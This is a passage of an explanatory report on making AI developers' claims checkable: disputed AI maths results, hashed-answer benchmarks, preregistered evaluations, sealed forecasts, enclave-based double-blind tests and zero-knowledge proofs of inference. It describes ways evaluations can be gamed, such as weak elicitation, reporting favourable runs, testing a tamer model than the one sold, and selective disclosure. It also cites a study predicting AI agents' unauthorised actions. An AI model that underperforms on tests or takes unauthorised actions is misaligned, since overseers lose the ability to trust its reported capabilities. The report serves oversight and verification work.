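| Solutions published | February 14, midnight | February 18 |
| Problems it counts as solved | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Human help with the proofs | Some | None, by its own account |
| Human choice among attempts | Yes, for some problems | Yes, between two versions of the system |

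The two companies together claim to have solved eight of the ten problems. The organisers did not formally grade any answers. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where one organiser works, puts the combined total for all AI models at six or more.

Problem 8 was the hardest to settle by expert review. Google's team consulted seven mathematicians; five accepted the proof and two thought it incomplete. According to Feng and colleagues, all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much detail a proof needs to count as "publishable after minor revisions".

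OpenAI disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful earlier, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts. Pachocki conceded that the method "leaves a lot to be desired". The introduction to Kolda's article calls the suggestions a clear breach of the rules. The model was also still being trained and improving during the week, so even a perfect record of the file would not establish which version had solved which problem.

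In the second round, held in May and June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran every test themselves (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They copied each system onto a fresh rented computer, gave it ten new problems and 24 hours, and kept the logs. About 30 referees then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least one system produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", whereas in February it was "not verified".

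The drawback of that control was that every system had to rely on publicly available models, which excluded unreleased ones like the model OpenAI had entered in February. Outsiders most need evidence about unreleased models, but a developer may not want to hand one over to a group of mathematicians.

### Benchmarks with hashed answers

First Proof could publish its answers after eight days because they were harmless, but a test of knowledge about biological weapons may never be safe to publish with its answers. In *Hashmarks*, Paul Bricman (2023) proposed publishing such a test with each correct answer replaced by its hash. A developer puts the question to its model, hashes the reply and compares the two hashes. If they match, the model answered correctly.

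The method works only for answers with one exact form, because "3 litres" and "three litres" have different hashes. It could not have graded First Proof, where a correct proof can take many forms.

Guessing is a more serious limit. The salt that protects an ordinary commitment has to be public here, or nobody could mark the test. A public salt stops an attacker from preparing a table of hashes in advance, but not from trying answers one at a time. The authors can use a deliberately slow hash function, as websites do for passwords, but at one second per guess, trying every whole number from 1 to 1,000 still takes under 17 minutes. Trying a million possible answers would take one machine 11 or 12 days, but a thousand machines could do it in about 17 minutes.

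Bricman also considered attacks that use capable language models. If a model can narrow the answer to a short list of candidates, an attacker can check each one against the published hash to find which is correct. The benchmark would then have helped someone obtain dangerous information, and such attacks get easier as models improve.

Few projects seem to have built directly on Hashmarks. Some researchers now run secret tests inside secure enclaves, which keeps even the hashed answers out of public view. The Ramanujan Machine (2026), a project on formulas for mathematical constants, also used hashes, but for contestants' answers. In July 2026 the organisers set a list of formulas to prove, some with known proofs that they kept encrypted and some with no known proof. Participants submitted solutions, and the project's website listed each submission's SHA-256 hash with a name and a time to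 the second. About 160 entries had been listed by the close. For the open problems, the organisers promised credit in order of submission.

This combines a deposit with a published hash, as a good escrow arrangement does. Readers can see that one contestant submitted the same two files twice, days apart, without learning anything about their contents.

### Who found it first

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, and the company says those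 prompts could not have influenced its model.

Dated commitments could settle part of this. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had sent a salted hash of each draft to a timestamp authority, they could now reveal the drafts and show how far they had got each week. OpenAI could do the same for the instructions it gave its AI agents at the start of their 88-hour run. If those instructions described the method, readers would know the agents had not found it unaided. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a harder version of the result, but that is no evidence of what they had in the summer.

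No set of hashes could show that OpenAI worked independently. Someone can pass on the idea behind a proof in a single sentence, and the recipient's files will look the same as if they had thought of it themselves. Even the news that a certain method works is valuable, because it saves a rival from spending months on the others. For the same reason, researchers should be careful how they label a commitment. Competitors who saw a public hash titled "Navier–Stokes, blowup" would learn from the title alone that somebody had made progress.

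The question about the prompts is a little easier to check. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked whether a partial solution to a problem of this kind that someone typed into ChatGPT could help a later model solve the problem first for somebody else. A developer could commit to its training data in a Merkle tree with entries sorted by hash. It could then prove that a particular text was missing by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the text's hash would fall between. This would rule out only that exact text, not a paraphrase, and only for the data the developer put into the tree. An outside investigator with access to the company's messages and training records would learn far more.

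The other case concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. It asks whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a set holds, where each condition involves three variables. Most computer scientists had assumed that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI released a refutation of this assumption on October 26, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, without human input.

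If Anthropic had entered a hash of the algorithm in a transparency log on October 16, it could prove that date to anyone. Without the hash, readers have to trust the company. The hash would also let readers check how much the "core algorithm" covered once Anthropic released it, which matters because an idea with a gap in it is a lesser achievement than a complete proof. Even a confirmed date would not show that Anthropic was first, because OpenAI published its result on October 26 but may have found it earlier. To support the phrase "without human input", Anthropic would also have had to seal the full log of the model's work.

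### Proofs that a computer can check

Nobody has to trust either company about whether its 3-SAT or Navier–Stokes result is correct, because OpenAI released both with proofs that a computer can check. Lean, the program mathematicians most often use for this, requires the author to write the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language. A small core program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If an author skips a step, Lean marks the proof as incomplete.

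The reader mainly has to check that the formal theorem matches the announced claim and that the author has not added assumptions. This takes some expertise, but much less than checking the whole argument by hand. A formal proof would also have avoided the disagreement over problem 8, because Lean rejects any step that is not fully justified.

If a developer seals such a proof and opens it years later, the file contains everything needed to check it. Few safety claims can be checked this way. "Our model cannot help a novice make a pathogen" is a claim about what would happen in countless conversations that nobody has had. The developer can seal its test logs, and a reader can later confirm that the model failed at the tasks it was tested on, but it might have succeeded with a better prompt. The reader may also be unable to repeat the tests if the developer has since deleted the model.

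Selective opening does less damage in mathematics too, because a correct proof remains correct even if its author also sealed a hundred wrong ones. But it matters when a company uses its proofs as evidence of its model's capability. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions, with Lean versions, to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, and said each cost under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

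## Preregistered evaluations and sealed forecasts

Before it started, OpenAI could have avoided that doubt by filing a list of every problem it meant to try. Scientists call this preregistration, which means recording a study's method and criteria for success with a third party before they know the results. A hash of finished results fixes only what a company says it found. With a preregistration, outsiders can later also check what the company planned to do and see which tests it changed or dropped.

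### What a developer would lodge

In the hypothetical from the first section, a developer's model scored 37.4% on a biological weapons test, and the developer's policy called for stricter safeguards at 50%. The developer could have lodged six items before running the test.

| Item | Example | What the company could no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces | Register one version and report on a tamer one |
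| Test version | Version 2, with a hash of all its questions | Drop questions that the model answered well |
| Elicitation method (how testers draw out the model's abilities) | The prompts, tools, extra training and working time | Make a half-hearted attempt and call the model incapable |
| Number of attempts | Ten per question, in five full runs, with the average as the result | Repeat the test and report the lowest score |
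| Pass threshold | Below 50% | Raise the limit to 55% after scoring 52% |
| Planned response | At 50% or more, no release without the stricter safeguards | Reach the limit and decide that closer monitoring will do |

The number of attempts can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 5% of its attempts. Testers who give it one try will usually report that it can't do the task. Over 50 tries, which an attacker can also make, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50). A company can also repeat the whole test and report the most favorable run. If a model averages 52% and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of five runs will average about 46%, which is under the threshold.

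The company may want to publish some items and keep others secret, since attackers could also use a good elicitation method to get the most out of the model. If it puts the items in a Merkle tree, it can reveal the threshold alone and still let others check it. A single hash of the whole plan can be checked only against the whole plan. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for how AI models' behaviour drifts in long coding sessions, hashed 15 preregistration documents and then blanked out the author line in six of them for anonymous review. Those six copies fail the hash check, although all 15 originals pass.

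The date on a plan doesn't prove that the company hadn't already run the test. The plan can rule this out by depending on something that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes such a plan. (P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until one gives the desired result.) The researchers tested 14 existing models, then on March 25, 2026 registered their datasets, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and a rule for which future models would count. Six models released later met the rule. A developer can't copy this directly, because it may have been using its next model internally for months. But a third party could write new questions after the developer registers, which would also stop the developer from preparing its model for them.

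### Four proposals

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for such plans, with working software. The user writes the metric, the threshold, a hash of the test data and a few other details into a short text file, and a program called falsify hashes it. In the project's example, a user locks a threshold of 0.85 and the model scores 0.934, so the program reports a pass. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after locking it, the program reports "TAMPERED", even though 0.934 meets both thresholds. An Estonian company, Falsify OÜ, runs the registry, which publishes the whole file by default but has a sealed option that publishes only the hash and timestamps.

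PRML fixes the test data and the threshold, but its first version does not require the model identifier, elicitation method, number of attempts or planned response. A company could therefore lock a threshold, try six versions of its model and report only the one that passed. In *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, a funding request from September 2026, the format's developer writes that nobody else uses it. He wanted an outsider to check, among other things, whether one sealed commitment could match two different sets of criteria.

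NIST, the US standards agency, has taken a looser approach. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft likens documenting criteria in advance to preregistration in science. Its practices are voluntary, and NIST announced no accompanying registry. NIST says the draft reflects its work with leading US AI organisations, but this doesn't show that any of them preregisters its tests.

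*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a fuller procedure in six phases. Evaluators define their goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan, then submit all of this to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before they collect data. At the end they file a report that explains every departure from the plan. The researchers worry about "post-registration", which means registering a study after running it. They suggest that reviewers ask for changes to the plan, which an evaluator who has already finished the experiment can't easily make.

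The PREP-Eval protocol has no registry of its own, although its designers say it will need one. They tried it on five existing studies and one hypothetical one, mostly by reconstructing what the original evaluators would have filed. They designed it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large lab does for a leading model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) relies more on independent experts than on records, and proposes giving those experts deep access to confidential information so they can check developers' safety claims. Its 48 authors, led by Miles Brundage of the auditing organisation AVERI, also recommend preregistering evaluation protocols before anyone knows the results. They describe four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. They say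 audits at the highest level are not yet feasible. None of their eight recommended next steps would create a registry of evaluations.

| | Who runs the registry | What the public sees | Use by leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRML | Falsify OÜ | The whole plan, or only its hash and timestamps | None, by its developer's account in September |
| NIST draft | Nobody | Whatever the evaluator reports | None announced |
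| PREP-Eval | Nobody yet; evaluators use an existing repository | The plan and report, if the evaluator makes them public | None reported |
| Frontier AI auditing | Nobody | Summaries or redacted versions of audit reports | None reported for preregistration |

Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in 2024 that it preregisters evaluations. Preregistration is rare in public benchmarks, however. According to falsify's project page, *Evaluation Cards* found that its preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks it covered. Some teams may have kept private plans, but outsiders can't check those.

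The proposals also do not fully cover human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. These studies are the best way to test a claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. NIST's draft deals with automated benchmarks, and Carro and colleagues say their protocol fits uplift studies less well. They point to psychology and the social sciences, which have established ways to run such experiments.

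### Forecasts about the next model

In a preregistration, a developer states what it will test. It could also forecast the results by committing to dated probabilities that its next model will have particular abilities or cross a risk threshold. The developer would probably want to keep such a forecast sealed at first, because rivals and investors could learn a lot from it about the unreleased model.

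A sealed forecast could show outsiders what a company's staff expected, which test results can't. After an accident, a company may say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. If its staff had sealed a forecast a year earlier that put the probability at 60%, opening it would show that they had foreseen it. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against writing one.

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

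Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose the invented developer seals four forecasts before it trains its next model:

| The next model will... | Probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| score 50% or more on the biological weapons test | 0.20 | No (0) | 0.04 |
| break into a simulated company network unaided | 0.70 | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
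| double the last model's score on a test of AI research | 0.40 | Yes (1) | 0.36 |
| have its safeguards bypassed by outside testers within a week | 0.90 | Yes (1) | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.50, so the score is 0.125. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 whatever happened. A template in the falsify software counts a score of 0.25 or less as a pass, so that forecaster would pass.

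The Brier score rewards honesty. If the company believes an event has probability q but writes down p, it expects to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The company controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. If it believes the chance is 20% but writes 5% to look reassuring, its expected score on that question worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825.

The score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. If one company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 5%, and nothing happens, their squared gaps are 0.000001 and 0.0025. Both scores look excellent, although the second company thought the disaster was 50 times as likely. A developer can also influence the outcomes it forecasts. If it predicts a low score on the weapons test, it can make the forecast come true by testing carelessly, so a forecast should refer to a test whose elicitation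 method the developer has already registered.

Two published cases come close to a sealed forecast, although neither comes from a leading developer or gives probabilities. The first is *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), an experiment on how AI models turn written theories into computer programs. On August 4, 2026, the researchers sealed a document stating what results would support their hypothesis. Four services timestamped the document's hash before the researchers drew the random numbers that assigned the experimental conditions. The results failed at least one of the criteria, and the researchers published the verdict "NOT_SUPPORTED" with the original file. The file's opening still describes the study as not yet run, because correcting it would have changed the hash.

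In the second case, *Lock #2* (sk8ordie84, 2026) describes a public prediction about PRML itself. The prediction, fixed by hash on May 8, was that at least three independent contributors would comment on the format within two weeks, but none did. Two days before the deadline, an audit also found that the registry had been showing eight separate users when there were only two.

### Selective opening

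The invented developer could lower its average from 0.125 over four forecasts to 0.047 over three by never opening its third forecast. Every hash and date would still be genuine, and outsiders could not tell that a forecast was missing.

A company can appear to forecast accurately without knowing anything by sealing every possible forecast. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and the company can hash and timestamp each set separately. A year later, exactly one set will match what happened. If the company opens only that one and doesn't mention the other 1,023, it will appear to have made ten correct predictions. Swindlers used the same trick with share tips sent by post. They sent different tips to different groups of readers, then wrote again only to those who had received the right one.

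Demanding a single hash isn't enough to prevent this, because that hash could be the root of a Merkle tree containing all 1,024 sets. Readers would have to notice that the company was opening one branch of a tree, with a proof of ten neighbouring hashes, and not a whole document. Three rules together do better:

1. The developer enters all its forecasts in one numbered series under its own name and puts the number inside each sealed message. Each set of questions gets one number, and a forecast outside the series doesn't count. *Foresight Arena* uses its round numbers in a similar way.
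2. The registry publishes how many forecasts the developer has lodged. A reader who sees one perfect forecast out of 1,024 won't be impressed.
3. The developer must open every forecast by a set date, and any that it leaves sealed gets the worst possible score of 1.

If the company in the extreme case had to open all 1,024 sets, its average Brier score would be 0.5, because half of the sets contain the wrong answer to any one question. That is twice as bad as answering 50% every time. The third rule needs an exception for forecasts that are still dangerous to publish, but a trusted outsider could score those in private.

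The same rules work for tests. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research, sets a fixed error budget, which is the total allowed chance of a false pass. Every confirmatory audit that starts counts against this budget, even if it crashes or never finishes. If the budget is 5% and the plan permits five audits, each might get 1%. A developer that abandons an audit halfway because the early results look bad has still used up that audit's 1%.

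Öztürk writes in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* that the PRML format does not commit users to publishing every claim they register, and treats selective publication as a matter of conduct. That is a reasonable limit for a file format, but someone else then has to make and enforce a rule that every registered claim be published.

### Anchors at a fixed rhythm

Developers increasingly use AI agents for their own research, and they may need to prove years later what those agents did on a given day. But if a company published a hash for every agent run, rivals could measure how much work its agents do from the number of hashes. If activity dipped at night, rivals could also tell how much the agents depend on human staff.

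Participants in an online discussion suggested two ways around this problem. The company could mix in hashes of random data, so that nobody can tell how many are real. Or it could publish one hash, called an anchor, every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened. Each anchor commits to the current state of a private log to which the company can only add entries.

The company could build this from the parts in the first section. It keeps its log in a Merkle tree. Every 50 milliseconds it takes the current root, adds a fresh salt, hashes the two together, then signs and publishes the result. Without a fresh salt, an unchanged log would produce identical anchors in a row, revealing that nothing had happened in between. Outsiders see 20 anchors a second, or 1,728,000 a day, however active the company is. At 32 bytes each, a day's anchors take up about 55 megabytes before signatures.

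If a company opened a record with an ordinary Merkle proof, the proof's length would reveal roughly how many records the log held. The proposal instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the record was in the log and that the company had only ever added records, without revealing anything about the log's size.

The interval between anchors determines how long the company has to alter a record before the next anchor fixes it. Fifty milliseconds is probably far shorter than necessary. For records that investigators will read months later, one anchor a minute (only 1,440 a day) would usually be enough.

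One participant worried that the anchors would become a valuable target if someone broke the hash function. Long random salts help keep the contents hidden even then, because a great many inputs would match each anchor. But a broken hash function could also let the company pass off a false log as the one behind an old anchor, so the company would have to switch to a new function before the old one was broken. A regular schedule of anchors also can't reveal an agent that the company never connected to the log. The idea is only a sketch, and the participant who described it relied on ChatGPT for the claim that it was feasible.

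### Objections to fixed plans

People who look for dangerous abilities in a new model often don't know in advance what they will try, because they change their prompts as they follow up anything odd. Economists have made a similar complaint about plans for analysing data. In *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans*, Kasy and Spiess (2022) note that critics object that such plans are burdensome and may prevent valid discoveries.

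Carro and colleagues reply that a preregistration only lets readers see which decisions the evaluators made in advance and which they made during the evaluation; it doesn't forbid anything. Evaluators can also explore first and then register a separate test to confirm what they found. For the exploratory part, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to record each change to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union.

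The objection is also weaker for bad news than for good news. If a tester accidentally gets a model to produce a working attack, the model can produce one, even if nobody planned the test. But a company that says its model can't do something is asking readers to believe that it looked hard and found nothing, so it needs the plan to show how hard it looked.

A developer may also register one version of a model, find a fault during testing and retrain it, so that the original plan no longer describes the model being tested. The simplest answer is to register again and keep the first plan on record. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) did this when it changed a prompt, locking a second round with its own hash and leaving the first in place.

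Small changes to a preregistered plan don't require a new one. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study that predicts AI agents' unauthorised actions from their internal states, includes a record of 16 preregistered experiments from early October 2026. Eight of them had no deviations. One had eight amendments, all made before the researchers had the labels those amendments affected. Another had an addition made after the results were in, which the researchers marked as exploratory. A reader can review this record in a few minutes and decide which changes look suspicious.

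A developer could still keep amending its plan and its model until it passed. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system that generates personalised content, limited the number of modifications in advance and kept a record of every failed attempt. It also ruled out tuning the system on the final test data once the researchers had seen it and then presenting the result as independent confirmation. An AI developer will not stop improving its model when it runs out of permitted modifications, but it could be required to get new test questions before continuing.

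Results go out of date after release too. Brundage and colleagues warn in the auditing paper that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them is no longer met. A registry could do the same by attaching each result to a model identifier, so that results don't carry over to a new version.

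The hardest objection to answer is that registration will become a formality, and medicine's experience with trial registries gives some reason to take it seriously. A company can file a vague plan or a threshold it is sure to meet, and its registration will look as good as anyone else's. Written rules may not prevent this. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme for testing AI products, asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results. Of the sandbox's 29 published case studies, falsify counts only three in which a reader can work out what separated a good result from a bad one.

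Brundage and colleagues, who fear that auditing could also turn into a "checkbox exercise", would let auditors set the metrics and criteria. This guards against easy thresholds better than any timestamp can, but it costs more, and a developer has little reason to accept an outsider's threshold unless a regulator, insurer or large customer insists. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't worth the effort for routine tests or very short deadlines, and recommend it mainly where the results will serve as evidence in audits and high-stakes decisions.

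Readers can get a rough idea of whether a registry is working by looking for failures in it. If a developer had registered 50 evaluations and passed every one, outsiders would have good reason to ask who chose the thresholds. PRML's project page describes a test of SynthID-Text, a hidden watermark for AI-written text, with six thresholds fixed on October 11, 2026, before the main run. The watermark met the threshold in 8 of 12 outcomes and missed it in 4, and the page lists all 12.

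## Proving which model was tested without revealing it

A developer that has registered its test plan and sealed its results could still have made up the results, or tested a cautious version of its model honestly and then sold a more capable one. Every hash would match in both cases. To rule out both, outsiders need evidence that a particular model received particular questions and gave particular answers, and that customers are using the same model.

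An outside evaluator could run the test, but either the evaluator or the developer would have to risk exposing a secret. If the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and they may end up in training data, on purpose or by accident. If the developer hands over its weights, it risks losing its most valuable property. According to *Double Blind Evals*, no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model's weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

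A secure enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment whose operator cannot read its contents. It lets both sides keep their secrets if they trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It doesn't require trust in any chip, but it takes far more computing.

### The Gemini pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the developer could not see the prompts. The auditing organisation AVERI tested the model on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, using reserve prompts that no model had ever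 processed. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

An enclave's security starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops.

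The signing key lets the hardware produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running inside the enclave. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. To check the enclave, a user sends it a random number that must appear in the attestation, so the operator cannot replay an old one. The attestation also contains a fresh public key, which the user can use to encrypt files that only this enclave can open.

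PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, builds a double-blind test on top of this:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code.
2. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege.
3. Each side requests an attestation and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.
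4. If their code has to fit together closely, each side uploads a dummy version of its material for the other to practise on.
5. Both sides upload the real weights, prompts and code over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should have it.

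Blacked-out code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them to the developer. To prevent this, PySyft's designers restrict the hidden parts to a list of basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it hasn't fully read.

In the general design, only summary scores leave the enclave, but in the AILuminate run, AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's answers. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anyone who investigates such a test years later will depend on what the two sides saved, because shutting down the enclave destroys the keys to everything left inside.

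### Where the pilot fell short

Google's engineers could not replace all of the proprietary code that runs Gemini with open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect all of that code or restrict it to the approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. The enclave's operating system is open source, but each build uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same hash, and must rely on the hashes Google publishes. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

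*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges these points, but they weaken its main security argument, which assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. The cloud provider in this case was Google, from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. A government testing a model for dangerous abilities would probably want the enclave on computers that don't belong to the model's developer.

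The pilot also did not establish which model was tested. The attestation covers the software the enclave starts with, but Google sent in the weights separately. The paper does not describe any comparison of those weights with the ones Google uses to serve its customers, and it does not give a hash of the model or a score. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run a test this way, but outsiders cannot use it to check any claim about Gemini's safety.

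The reported computing overhead is below 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 article by the chip maker Nvidia, not from measurements during the pilot. The participants found that lawyers and code reviewers, not computers, were the main bottleneck. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia H100, the graphics chip (GPU) that many AI companies use. The largest models need many chips working together, and the researchers plan to extend the method to such clusters.

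Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute rehearsed the procedure in 2024 with GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, and five rows of a public biology dataset. They learned which security features and conveniences were missing. Because the model and the data were public, the rehearsal did not show whether either organisation would trust an enclave with a real secret.

### From the audit to the customer

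*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design from the University of Cambridge, goes further towards showing that customers get the model that passed the test. The enclave hashes the weights, the test code and the test data, runs the test, and signs a statement that ties all three hashes to the result. It then publishes the statement in a transparency log.

When a customer later opens a session, a new enclave fetches the statement from the log and hashes the weights the developer has loaded. If this hash doesn't match the one in the statement, the enclave stops. Otherwise, it signs a record for every reply, linking it to the customer's prompt, the model and the model's audit result. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car operator who, after an accident, has to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

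The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves and used it to test Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These enclaves could not use graphics chips and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
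| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and 21.7 times as much as a graphics chip. Their prices support the first figure, but the second is the ratio between an ordinary processor without an enclave and a graphics chip. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

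The enclave accounts for only a small part of that overhead, since it ran about 10% slower than the same four cores without one. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves on graphics chips might cut the overhead to about five times. The Gemini pilot has since used such an enclave.

A separate problem is that an audit of a compressed model may not hold for the full one. The enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the full model, and the researchers would then let the audit apply to both. But the full model answered 7.5 percentage points more of the knowledge questions correctly. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a gap of that size could put the two models on opposite sides of a safety threshold.

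### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Running a trained language model, called inference, takes billions of simple calculations. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the developer shows that a model with particular hidden weights produces a given reply to a given prompt. The checker must be able to confirm this without seeing the weights or repeating the calculations.

A single false step among billions could change the reply, and checking a few random steps would almost certainly miss it. The developer therefore encodes its calculations so that every error spreads widely. Just as two points determine a line, a list of 1,000 numbers determines a curve of degree 999. The developer computes this curve at 2,000 points and commits to all of them in a Merkle tree. Two different curves of this degree meet at no more than 999 points, so changing even one number in the list changes the curve at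 more than half of the 2,000 points.

The rules of the calculation become equations between such curves. If the developer uses enough points, one false step makes the equations fail at more than half of them. A check at one random point then has a better than even chance of exposing the error, and the chance that 100 such checks all miss it is below 1 in 2^100.

The developer also mixes random values into the curves so that the points it opens reveal nothing about the weights. It derives the points from a hash of its commitment, so it can't pick convenient ones and nobody else has to be present to choose them. The finished proof is a file that anyone can check, immediately or years later.

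### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype of this kind that its Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on a 4-bit version of Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and the computation needed for a proof grows with the smaller number.

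The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It then produces a proof of about 19 MB for each request of up to 1,024 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a customer can check a proof in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor, without access to the weights.

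FlashProve generates proofs for about 110 tokens per second on one H100, which takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000 times as fast.

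FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second includes the tokens of the prompt. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, reports that by default each proof checks only one token of the reply, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. FlashProve reaches its top speed by working on 24 requests at once, and a batch of full-length requests takes at least 221 seconds, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). That works out to one checked token about every nine seconds.

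An optional setting in FlashProve checks every token of a stored reply, but its standard is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. FlashProve also doesn't check the random sampling that chat services use to vary their wording. If someone cuts a reply short, the proof still passes, but it covers only the shorter reply.

A multiple-choice test requires proving only one token per question, because each answer is a single letter. If the hypothetical developer's weapons test had 1,000 such questions of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could prove all the answers in about 2.6 hours. The checker would still have to see the questions, so it would need to be an auditor or a government body rather than the public. A hacking test in which the model works for hours would far exceed the 1,024-token limit.

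Another complication is that ordinary inference has no single correct result. Chips round fractions, and the rounding varies with how they group the work, so the same model can give slightly different answers to the same prompt. FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. According to Solberg, this version's top choice differed from the usual 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another. A developer would have to sell the whole-number version or persuade outsiders that the two are equally safe.

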